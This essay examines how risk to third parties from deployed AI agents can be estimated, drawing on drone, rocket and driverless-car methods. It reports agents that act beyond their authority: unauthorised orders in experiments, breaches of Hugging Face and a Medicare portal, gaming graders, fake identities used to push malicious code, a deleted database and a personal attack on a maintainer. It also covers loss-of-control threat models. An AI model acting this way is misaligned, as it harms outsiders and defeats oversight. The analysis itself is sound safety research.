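# Risk assessment for deployed AI agents that act in shared environments

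## What is being estimated when an AI agent's risk is assessed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by acting through tools, accounts or machines. For example, an agent can send a letter, read the reply and act on it, while a chatbot only drafts the letter for a person to send. Risk assessment for agents means estimating what harm they could do and how likely that harm is. Engineers have made such estimates for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. Unlike a reactor, which stays on its owner's site, an agent works in places that other people also use, so its failures can harm people who had no part in the decision to run it.

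A chain of bakeries might use an agent to buy supplies. The agent has a company email address, a payment account and a web browser. The purchasing manager asks it to get quotes for 20,000 printed cake boxes, pick the best, and prepare an order of up to €6,000 for her to approve.

The bakery chain is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and sets what it may do. The email network, the suppliers' websites and the payment system make up a shared environment, meaning one that the agent uses alongside people and systems the operator does not control. A third party is a person or organisation that the agent can harm and that neither runs it nor agreed to the risk. The printer who makes the boxes is a third party because it agreed to trade with the chain, but not to print boxes that the agent ordered without anyone's approval. The customers whose invoices are in the mailbox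 are also third parties.

The agent's scope is the set of actions and effects that the operator has permitted for the task. For example, an agent may be permitted to write to suppliers and fill in an order, but not to place the order without approval. An out-of-scope effect is a change that the agent brings about outside its scope. If the agent presses "buy" without approval and the bank refuses the payment, the agent has made an out-of-scope attempt but caused no out-of-scope effect. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, requiring that the agent took an action outside the authorised set, that the environment changed as a result, and that nothing interrupted the change. The agent's intent does not affect the classification. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) likewise counts any action aimed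 at a resource outside the permitted set as an out-of-scope attempt, whatever the reason for it.

Real scopes are vaguer than this. The manager probably never told the agent not to sign its emails as the chief executive. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers breaches of implicit policies as well as explicit ones. That seems right, but it means somebody has to write down what everyone took for granted, preferably before an incident.

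A hazard is an event or state that can lead to harm. The unapproved order is a hazard, and the harm comes if the printer produces 20,000 boxes with the chain's logo and the chain will not pay. If the manager notices after ten minutes and cancels the order, the hazard has occurred but nobody has lost anything. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

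Two more terms, exposure and severity, describe what happens once a hazard exists. Exposure is the third parties the hazard could reach, weighted by how likely it is to reach them and for how long. An agent that can write only to twelve approved suppliers exposes twelve firms, while one with access to the whole mailbox and the open web exposes far more. Severity is the size of the harm to those reached, including how far anyone can reverse it. Unlike a mistaken payment, which a bank can return, a leaked invoice cannot be recalled.

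### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick wrote for engineers who were arguing about reactors, and their definition has outlasted the argument. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩ of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

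R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The short list below gives scenarios for one year of the purchasing agent's operation. The numbers are invented, and at most one scenario happens that year.

| Scenario | Probability | Third parties reached | Loss to each | Total damage | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent places an unapproved order, which the chain cancels too late | 0.1 | 1 | €4,000 | €4,000 | €400 |
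| Agent sends eight suppliers each other's confidential prices | 0.05 | 8 | €1,000 | €8,000 | €400 |
| Agent emails customers' invoices to the whole address book | 0.001 | 20,000 | €20 | €400,000 | €400 |

The damage in each row is exposure multiplied by severity. Exposure here is an expected number of victims: 40,000 customers who each have an even chance of a leak count as 20,000. Multiplying by the probability and adding up the rows gives the expected loss:

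expected loss = Σ (probability × exposure × severity) = €1,200 a year

Writing a risk as separate factors that an assessor estimates one by one is called decomposition. Drone regulators use a version of it, since a falling aircraft comes down at a particular place and time. One advantage is that the result can be compared with other costs. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page for engineers, gives the unit as euros per year, which anyone can compare with an insurance premium or a human buyer's salary.

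Kaplan and Garrick nevertheless thought "probability times consequence" was a misleading definition of risk, and preferred "probability *and* consequence". All three rows of the table come to €400, yet the chain could easily cover the cancelled order, while the leak might put it out of business. They proposed instead a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of reaching at least that level. For the bakery, the curve falls from 0.151 at €4,000 to 0.051 at €8,000 and 0.001 at €400,000. Nobody can recover this curve from the expected loss, which is only its average.

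Damage also comes in different kinds. The €20 for a leaked invoice is one assessor's price for a loss of privacy, and another assessor might choose €2 or €200. Kaplan and Garrick would keep the kinds separate. In an analysis of a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, they tabulated the probability that at least a given number of people would receive at least a given dose, without combining the number of people and the dose into one figure.

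The probabilities are themselves uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which is how often an event would happen if the chain ran its agent for a great many years, from a probability, which measures how confident an assessor is. No purchasing agent has run long enough to measure the 0.001 in the last row, so it is a guess about a frequency. A single figure such as €1,200 a year doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Kaplan and Garrick put a probability distribution on the frequency, which turns the single risk curve into a family of curves. An assessor can then report, for example, being 90% confident that a leak happens no more often than once in 200 years.

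The list is also incomplete. Critics of the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 said they worried more about the accidents its writers had not thought of than about the ones it included. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" row to the list and estimating its probability in the same way as the rest, starting from the evidence that no such event had happened yet. This works better for turbines than for agents. Years of operation without such an event are good evidence about a machine that stays the same, but an operator may replace the model inside an agent several times a year, and each replacement makes the old record less relevant.

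Finally, a total of €1,200 does not show who pays it. This matters more for agents than it did for reactors, because third parties often do not know that an agent is there. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said there was no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he did not know it contained a rattlesnake. They count awareness itself as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road runs less risk than one who does not. Similarly, a printer who knew that software had written an order might call to confirm it before starting the press.

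### Three meanings of loss of control

The event that assessors of AI agents most want to estimate is usually called "loss of control", but the term means different things in different fields. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed how other industries use it. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In car safety it means a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry it can also mean that radioactive material has been lost. In the aircraft and car examples, the operator is trying to steer and the machine no longer responds.

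The purchasing agent would stop at once if the manager told it to, but it can still go wrong while she is at lunch. In the agent sense, loss of control means that an agent is acting outside its scope and its operator has not stopped it. The US agencies call this a "control incident", and their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outside parties, both of which are risks for the bakery. The agencies exclude actions that an adversary instructed. If a fraudulent supplier hides text in its web page that makes the agent pay the wrong account, an attack known as prompt injection, this is not in itself a control incident under the guidance. The exclusion makes sense for a developer who wants to know what its model does unprompted, but not for the printer whose payment went to the wrong account. An estimate of third-party risk therefore has to include such cases, and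 an assessor who uses counts based on the guidance has to add them.

The society-wide sense of "loss of control" covers much larger events. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. From here on, "loss of control" without a label refers to the agent sense.

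*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two views on whether losing control is itself a harm. One view is that it is, since people suffer from having lost control whatever follows. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. The second view suits estimation better. Under it, an unapproved order that the manager catches in time counts toward the probability estimate but adds nothing to the damage estimate.

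Most control incidents at a bakery could not grow into a society-wide loss, because their effects end there. An out-of-scope order of boxes, for example, leads only to a dispute over the bill. The worrying cases are those in which an out-of-scope effect gives the agent more access. If an agent rented cloud servers on the company card, and could copy itself to them and create its own logins, the manager could no longer shut all of it down. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause a society-wide loss once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a malfunction. Since malfunctions would continue even if researchers solved misalignment, Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society would never face such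 a threat. Their argument is about what happens eventually, and they do not estimate how likely any scenario is. Some experts reject the premise because they expect that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first or that the necessary capabilities will never arrive.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues argued that a society-wide loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. They found only rudimentary forms of the capabilities, in laboratory settings. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported the panel's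 finding that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that the same mechanisms could produce worse outcomes in more capable agents, and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

### The risk of a model and the risk of a deployment

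An agent's risk depends on where it is deployed, so the bakery can't look up its risk in the test results that AI developers publish for their models. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is a model plus its tools, accounts and instructions. Bengio and colleagues call the use case and its technical and institutional context the deployment environment, and pick out three features that affect both how likely a loss of control is and how bad it would be. Criticality is the importance of the systems the agent touches, which is higher when the same model buys insulin for a hospital than when it buys cake boxes for a bakery. Access covers the channels through which the agent can affect the world, such as a web browser. Permissions are what it may do through those channels, for instance whether it may only prepare an order or also place one. Bengio and colleagues were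 writing about society-wide loss of control, but their reasoning also applies to a single agent.

For single agents, there is also an experiment by Ying and colleagues, who ran five models through simulated office tasks. In one task, vendor procurement, the agents were forbidden to place a binding order. They were under pressure to finish and had access to the order function, but could complete the task in a permitted way throughout. Partway through, the software replaced the agent's working history with a summary that left out the rules on authorisation. Real agent software also summarises the history when it gets too long. The agents placed the order in 80% of 25 runs. With the rules restored and everything else unchanged, they placed it in none. Across ten such domains, the rates were 62% without the rules and 0% with them. In a separate experiment on six other domains, agents that lacked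 the rules but had no executable way to overstep them caused no out-of-scope effects in 300 runs.

So the same model can look reckless or blameless depending on its surroundings. I would not rely too much on the zeros, if only because seeing none in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

In the six-domain experiment, agents with the opportunity to overstep did so in about 9% of runs even when they still had all their rules. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary summarising software drops them. The bakery would have to measure that for its own software. The model still matters too, since rates in the worst condition ranged from 30% for one model to 92% for another.

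Bouke separates the chance that an agent attempts an out-of-scope action from the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect, but warns against treating the first as a property of the agent and the second as a property of the environment. What an agent attempts depends on what the environment offers and on which earlier attempts it blocked. A test in one setting therefore gives an attempt rate for that setting.

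*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no standard approval covers a "generic" vehicle in every domain. It concludes that general-purpose models likewise need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

Even for a single use, an agent's risk can change over time. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds two items to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets: what the operator's records contain, and which parts of the system may change. Its typical case is an agent whose every action goes through a gate, which can allow the action, end the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try again. The risk can change if the gate is made stricter, the model is replaced, the workspace is shared with other agents, or the agent is told that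 the gate exists. If the bakery raises the order limit to €60,000, or its software vendor changes the model, the €1,200 figure no longer describes the agent that the bakery runs.

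## How is risk divided into probability, exposure and severity where harm has a place and a time?

A drone that its pilot can no longer control can hurt only the people it comes down on, so regulators can use a map to estimate how many people that is likely to be, then work out how rarely the drone must fail. Europe does this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for drone flights that need permission but not the full certification of an airliner. The current version is *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union adopted it in September 2025 through *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance from its aviation safety agency, EASA.

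SORA starts from the target that drone flights should kill fewer than one third party on the ground per million flight hours. Third parties do not include crew members or others who have agreed to take part. The target keeps the risk from drones no higher than the risk from manned aviation, a level the public already accepts. A separate target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per ten million flight hours where pilots keep their own aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them.

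### From a map to a required reliability

The operator begins by drawing the flight on a map. The innermost zone is the flight geography, where the drone normally flies. A contingency volume surrounds it. The drone enters this volume only when something has gone wrong, and the crew must then bring it back or land it. The two zones together make up the operational volume. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the operational volume where a drone that has left the volume should come down. By default, the strip's width is about equal to the drone's flight height. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and a drone reaches it only by flying away. It extends as far as the drone could travel in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For a drone with a top speed of 30 metres per second, the distance is 5.4 km.

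At any moment the flight is either "in control" or in "loss of control". It is in control as long as the crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger, even if the drone has strayed into the contingency volume. It is in loss of control when no contingency procedure can deal with the situation, or when the outcome, as EASA puts it, "highly relies on providence". Unlike loss of control in the agent sense, this depends on whether the crew can still manage the drone, so a crash inside the permitted volume also counts as loss of control.

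The calculation behind SORA multiplies a handful of factors. Jiang, Blom and Rattanagraikanakorn (2024), in *Enhancing safety feedback to the design of small, unmanned aircraft*, give the common form:

expected deaths per flight hour = λ × ρ × (1 − P_shelter) × A × P(death | impact)

Here λ is the number of crashes per flight hour, ρ is the number of people per unit of ground area, P_shelter is the chance that a person is under cover, and A is the area in which the crashing drone would strike someone. The last factor is the chance that a person who is struck dies. In the terms used for the purchasing agent, λ is the probability, the middle three factors give the exposure, and the last is the severity.

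A simplified example shows how this produces a requirement. Suppose that a drone flies over countryside with 100 people per square kilometre, that it would strike anyone within 10 square metres, that everybody is outdoors, and that every loss of control ends in a crash that kills whoever it strikes. A square kilometre is a million square metres, so:

deaths per loss of control = 100 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

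permitted losses of control per hour = 0.000001 / 0.001 = 0.001

The crew may lose control of the drone at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, the limit for the same drone would be once in 100,000 hours.

Under EASA's system, the operator looks up a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size and speed and the highest population density anywhere under the operational volume or the buffer. Each step up represents roughly ten times as many people at risk. Mitigations lower the class, by one point if most people below are indoors and the drone would not break through a roof, and by up to two points for something that softens the impact, such as a parachute. A separate air risk class describes how often the drone would meet manned aircraft.

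The two classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI and states how confident the authority must be that the flight will stay in control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document on keeping drones inside their permitted area, converts the level into a maximum rate of loss of control, 10 to the power of minus SAIL per flight hour. At SAIL II, for example, a drone must lose control less than once in a hundred flight hours. The table applies this to a drone up to 3 metres across, without mitigations, in airspace that manned aircraft rarely use.

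| Highest density under the flight (people per km²) | Ground risk class | SAIL | Control may be lost at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody except those involved | 1 | I | 10 hours |
| Under 5 | 3 | II | 100 hours |
| Under 50 | 4 | III | 1,000 hours |
| Under 500 | 5 | IV | 10,000 hours |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | V | 100,000 hours |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | VI | 1,000,000 hours |
| Over 50,000 | 8 | Outside SORA | – |

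The drone over the countryside falls in the row for under 500 people per square kilometre, where the limit on loss of control is ten times stricter than the multiplication gives. The limit is stricter because the row covers densities up to five times higher, and because EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) assign a critical area of 65 square metres to the whole size group. Subtracting a point for sheltering would bring the limit back to one loss of control in 1,000 hours. The rounding can also be too lenient. With 500 people per square kilometre, a critical area of 65 square metres and one loss of control in 10,000 hours, the multiplication gives about three deaths per million hours, so the classes meet the target only approximately.

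Nobody measures these rates before the flight. EASA describes the SAIL as a level of confidence and not a quantity. The operator has to show that the flight meets up to 17 safety objectives, including ones for crew training, maintenance and the radio link. The operator of a low-risk flight can often just declare that it meets them, while for the riskiest flights the authority or a body it appoints checks the evidence. SORA therefore relies on the assumption that an operator with the right equipment and procedures will lose control no more often than the SAIL allows.

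That presumption rests on little data. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI* divides the permitted rate among possible causes by assuming that technical failures account for 10% of losses of control. The agency concedes that the share may be higher for drones, which are more automated than manned aircraft, but that no data exist to support another figure. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), an industry white paper, reports a consensus among manufacturers and operators that the assumed probabilities of a drone flying away are unrealistic and have no basis in real data. Those companies would save money under laxer assumptions, so their word alone would be weak evidence, but EASA's admission makes their complaint easier to believe.

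### Keeping the drone near the people already counted

The ground risk class covers only people under the flight and in the buffer. For people farther away, SORA relies on containment measures, such as a system that cuts the motors when the drone crosses a boundary. According to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a drone flies away only if the crew loses control, the drone does not crash in the operational volume or the buffer, the containment fails, and the drone then leaves the buffer.

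EASA requires low, medium or high containment depending on the drone's size and SAIL, how many people live in the adjacent area, and whether a large crowd could gather within a kilometre. A higher SAIL permits weaker containment. For example, a 3-metre drone flying next to a city that averages just under 50,000 people per square kilometre, most of them under cover, needs medium containment at SAIL II but only low containment at SAIL III, because a SAIL III drone should lose control a tenth as often.

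The agency uses the highest density for the ground under the flight but the average density for the adjacent area. It reasons that a drone flying away could go in any direction for any length of time, so no one spot is more likely to be hit than another. By contrast, an operator that plans a route over a village knows where the drone will be.

Severity hardly enters the calculation. SORA estimates deaths and leaves out injuries, partly because deaths are clearly defined and almost always reported. A finer estimate would be difficult. Jiang and colleagues examine the DJI Phantom III, a 1.21 kg camera drone that falls at about 18 metres per second and so hits with about 196 joules of energy. Under a formula from US military test ranges, a blow of that energy to the head of an average man is almost certain to kill him, and one to the abdomen kills about 83% of the time. Other published models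 give very different results for the same drone, and accidents with small drones are too scarce to show which is right.

### Rockets, and harm given that the failure happens

A new rocket has no long record of flight hours, so US regulators set their limits per launch. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the launch rule in the US federal regulations (eCFR), limits the expected number of casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, among the general public to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, or an average of one in ten thousand launches. It also limits each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 × 10⁻⁶ per launch. The individual limit protects people who live near the flight path. Under the collective limit alone, a launch could expose the only resident of a farmhouse to a one in ten thousand chance of death or serious injury, as long as nobody else was at risk.

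Analysts calculate expected casualties by simulating failures. They take a way in which the rocket could fail, such as an engine shutting down or a tank bursting, and work out where the fragments would land. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives a simplified formula for the casualties from one such event:

E[C | event] = Σ P(impact) × N(fragments) × N(people) × P(casualty)

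The sum covers every group of fragments and every population centre they could hit. Multiplying this sum by the probability of the event, then adding the products for all events, gives the expected casualties for the launch.

The weak point is the probability. Wilde (2019), in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, reports that even the most reliable expendable rockets had failed in about 1% of launches, and new ones from experienced manufacturers in about 30% of their first launches. He names the failure probability as typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. The rule therefore adds a limit that does not depend on it. Conditional expected casualties are the casualties to expect if the failure happens:

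E[C | event] = expected casualties from the event / probability of the event

Conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a given failure occurs, must not exceed 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure unless the operator has another safeguard. Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of failing and an average of 0.01 casualties per failure. Its overall expected casualties are 0.0001, which just meets the collective limit, but its conditional expected casualties are ten times too high. The operator would then need a system that can end the flight safely, for instance by cutting the thrust or destroying the rocket before it reaches a town. If conditional expected casualties exceed 0.01, that system has to meet a stricter standard.

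An operator can instead try to prove that its rocket is reliable enough, but the FAA calculates that showing a failure rate of 8 in a million with only 50% confidence would take about 87,000 flights without a failure.

For the conditional limit, the regulator recommends calculating the figure for each second of flight, because averaging over a longer period could hide the few seconds in which a failure would drop debris on a town. It also sets no minimum probability for a "reasonably foreseeable" failure. A failure counts if a methodical assessment of the whole system would identify it, and the regulator does not consider brainstorming methodical enough.

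The same hazard can pose a very different risk in a different place because exposure changes. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003, searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces of debris, yet nobody on the ground was hurt. That was the most likely outcome, though some people called it a miracle. Wilde describes a study for the accident board that put the chance of at least one casualty at about 20%, given when and where the shuttle broke up. If the shuttle had come in one orbit later and the same debris had fallen on Houston, the greater exposure would have raised that chance to between 89% and 98%.

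### Driverless cars, where the harm can be counted

Waymo's driverless cars are AI agents that share the street with other road users. The natural unit of exposure is the mile, and Waymo's cars have driven so many that analysts can find the average risk by counting crashes, without multiplying estimated factors.

Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This is far better evidence than a drone operator's presumed failure rate because it comes from real streets and includes failures the engineers didn't anticipate. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the same mileage provides weaker evidence about them.

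The average is also a poor guide to unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

If nobody was hurt, these events were hazards without harm, like the bakery's unapproved order that the manager cancels in time, and they don't add to a count of injury crashes. Even if such situations did lead to injuries, the average injury rate might barely change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100,000 miles driven is through a construction closure, and that a car is 100 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. Its overall injury rate would be only 0.1% higher than if closures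 were as safe as other roads, but the risk to road workers in the closure would be 100 times as high.

As with rockets, it would help to have a conditional figure for how often a car does something dangerous when it meets a closure. California in effect treated the setting separately from the average when it barred the cars from freeways but let them keep running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

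### What the physical methods assume

The calculations for drones, rockets and cars share five assumptions, all of them open to question for an agent that works online:

- The harm stays within a bounded area. A car can hit only what is on or near the road, and for a drone the adjacent area ends at 35 km.
- Somebody knows, at least roughly, how many people are in that area.
- The activity has a natural unit, such as a flight hour, a launch or a mile, and twice as many units mean about twice the risk.
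- Physics puts a ceiling on the harm. A drone that strikes everyone within 65 square metres would hit about three people, even in a city centre with 50,000 people per square kilometre.
- Failures do not choose their victims. An engine does not fail because of who is underneath.

Even for drones, population density is known only approximately. The population maps EASA offers operators give a single value for each area at all hours. Maps drawn from census data can show a shopping district as empty because nobody lives there. The University of Southampton's *Model functionality* (2024) uses traffic counts to estimate how many people are on the roads, and finds that density in the same area varies widely over time. Averaging along the route causes another error. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* explains that an average per flight hour suits passengers, who are at risk for the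 whole flight, better than people on the ground, who are at risk only while the drone is nearby. SORA avoids this error by using the highest density under the flight, but that overstates the risk of a long flight that crosses one small village.

The University of Southampton describes the usual method as a chain of independent events, each with its own probability. The most important assumption in multiplying these probabilities concerns the victims: failures must be no more common where there are more people. Otherwise, multiplying an average failure rate by an average population density gives the wrong answer. If the phones in a crowd jammed a drone's radio link, for example, the product would be too low. If a hijacker steered the drone into a stadium, the average density would be irrelevant.

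SORA avoids having to assess the hijacker by excluding security. EASA also excludes privacy, data protection, liability, insurance and environmental protection from the method, and limits it to sudden events such as a crash, which rules out chronic harm such as toxic emissions over a long period. Damage to critical infrastructure needs a separate assessment, because countries differ in how seriously they take it and it is hard to quantify. National authorities may consider other kinds of harm, including financial loss, but SORA gives them no way to calculate it. A SORA assessment would include neither the printer's unpaid boxes nor the customers' leaked invoices.

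## What harm have AI agents done to third parties, and can a rate be computed from it?

Developers and governments have published a growing list of incidents involving online AI agents since 2025. Most happened while developers were testing models, and the harm investigators found was mostly small. A rate of incidents per task can't be computed from public data because nobody has published how many tasks those agents carried out in the same period. Waymo, by contrast, can compute an injury crash rate by dividing its injury crashes by the miles its cars have driven.

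### Incidents during testing

The largest incident is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which the UN panel examined. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began in internal cybersecurity evaluations that the company ran under reduced safeguards. Each agent had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program inside the test. Some agents instead searched other companies' computers for the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Agents running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

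Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and was still checking whether the intruders had reached any customer's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two other third parties involved, a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user with an account on another service, which OpenAI did not name.

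OpenAI blames four patterns in the agents' behaviour. They cheated to get a higher score, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and adopted goals from one another. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

A month before the breach, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records. According to an OpenAI email in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent also read parts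 of the program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI has said less about the cause of this incident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models were trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, but the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and security analysts worked on the case overnight. The government's main loss was probably the cost of investigating.

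*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

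AISI names several causes. The agents were persistent, they had open access to the internet, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent behaved the same way despite having everything it needed to solve the challenge within the rules.

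The cases from Google and Anthropic mostly involve tests that reached real companies by mistake. In May 2026, Google's Gemini intruded into three real systems during an evaluation by Irregular, an outside testing firm, and stopped each time it identified the target as real. Bouke, whose audit draws on the developers' and evaluators' reports, attributes the intrusions to an open internet connection, an exposed or shared credential, and a test target that matched a real system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real system in much the same way, and a misconfiguration also contributed in that case.

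In another of Anthropic's cases, the target of the test expired after 24 hours. The agent compromised an unrelated computer and stopped the attack when it detected that the computer was not its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working, and it tried seven more times. Bouke classes all of these as effects outside the permitted scope but does not record what the affected companies lost.

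### Incidents in ordinary use

In July 2025 an agent deleted a production database, the live database that a business runs on. This is the only incident in Bouke's audit that involved a deployed agent. The agent acted in a way its operator had prohibited, and it could do so because it had permission to change live data. Such a deletion harms the operator first. Customers whose records were in the database would be third parties, but the audit has no column for who was harmed.

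Two other cases look more like what the bakery's purchasing agent might do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and it removed a stranger from the list to make room. The assistant could not undo this, according to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. In the other case, a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic (2026) cites this episode as a real-world warning sign.

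The stranger lost a place in a queue and the maintainer was publicly attacked. These harms are small, but they fell on identifiable people who had no part in running the agent. Investigators did not find such harm in most of the test incidents. Neither case is among the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, which includes only those reported first-hand by the developer, the evaluator or a public body. People who run an assistant at home do not normally write incident reports.

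### What the audit counts

Bouke searched for public incidents between January 2025 and September 26, 2026. Of the 22 that qualified, 12 happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. Three began in training or evaluation environments and reached public services, and the last was the deleted database. Twenty produced an effect outside the permitted scope. The other two were experiments whose designers kept every effect inside the test environment.

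In six of the 22 incident reports, the agent could not complete its task within its scope. Another nine reports lack the detail to tell, so the true number could be as high as 15. A second reader of the same reports agreed with the first on this question only 55% of the time, mostly because they disagreed about whether a report had enough detail to judge. Thirteen reports state that the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking a human, but only one of the 22 states whether the agent had a way to stop, and in that case the command did not work.

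An attempt that a firewall blocks rarely leads to a published report, so failures are underrepresented in the 22 and these counts can't be read as probabilities. In particular, 20 out of 22 doesn't mean that an out-of-scope attempt succeeds 91% of the time. Bouke notes that the reports give neither the number of attempts before the successful one nor the number that the environment blocked.

Only one of the 22 cases came from a deployment, but this does not show that deployed agents are safer than agents under test. Developers record and search their test runs, and they have started to publish what they find. A bakery that uses an agent has no comparable review and little reason to report that the agent ordered the wrong boxes.

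The six impossible tasks raise a similar problem. They suggest that impossible tasks are dangerous only if such tasks are rare among all the tasks agents get, and for most of the incidents nobody has said how rare they are. The Hugging Face case is an exception. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, 93% came from those 198. If D is the number of tasks discussed, then:

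share of never-solved tasks discussed = 0.93 × D / 198

share of other tasks discussed = 0.07 × D / 700

ratio = (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

D cancels out, so Bouke can conclude that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one, assuming that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, and talking on the board is different from breaking into a company. Still, this is much stronger evidence about difficult tasks than six out of 22, because it includes the tasks on which nothing went wrong. The figure is only relative, so an agent could be 47 times as likely to misbehave on a hard task and still do so very rarely.

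### The missing denominator

To get from a number of published incidents to a rate, an assessor would need three further quantities:

published incidents = runs × rate × share noticed × share disclosed

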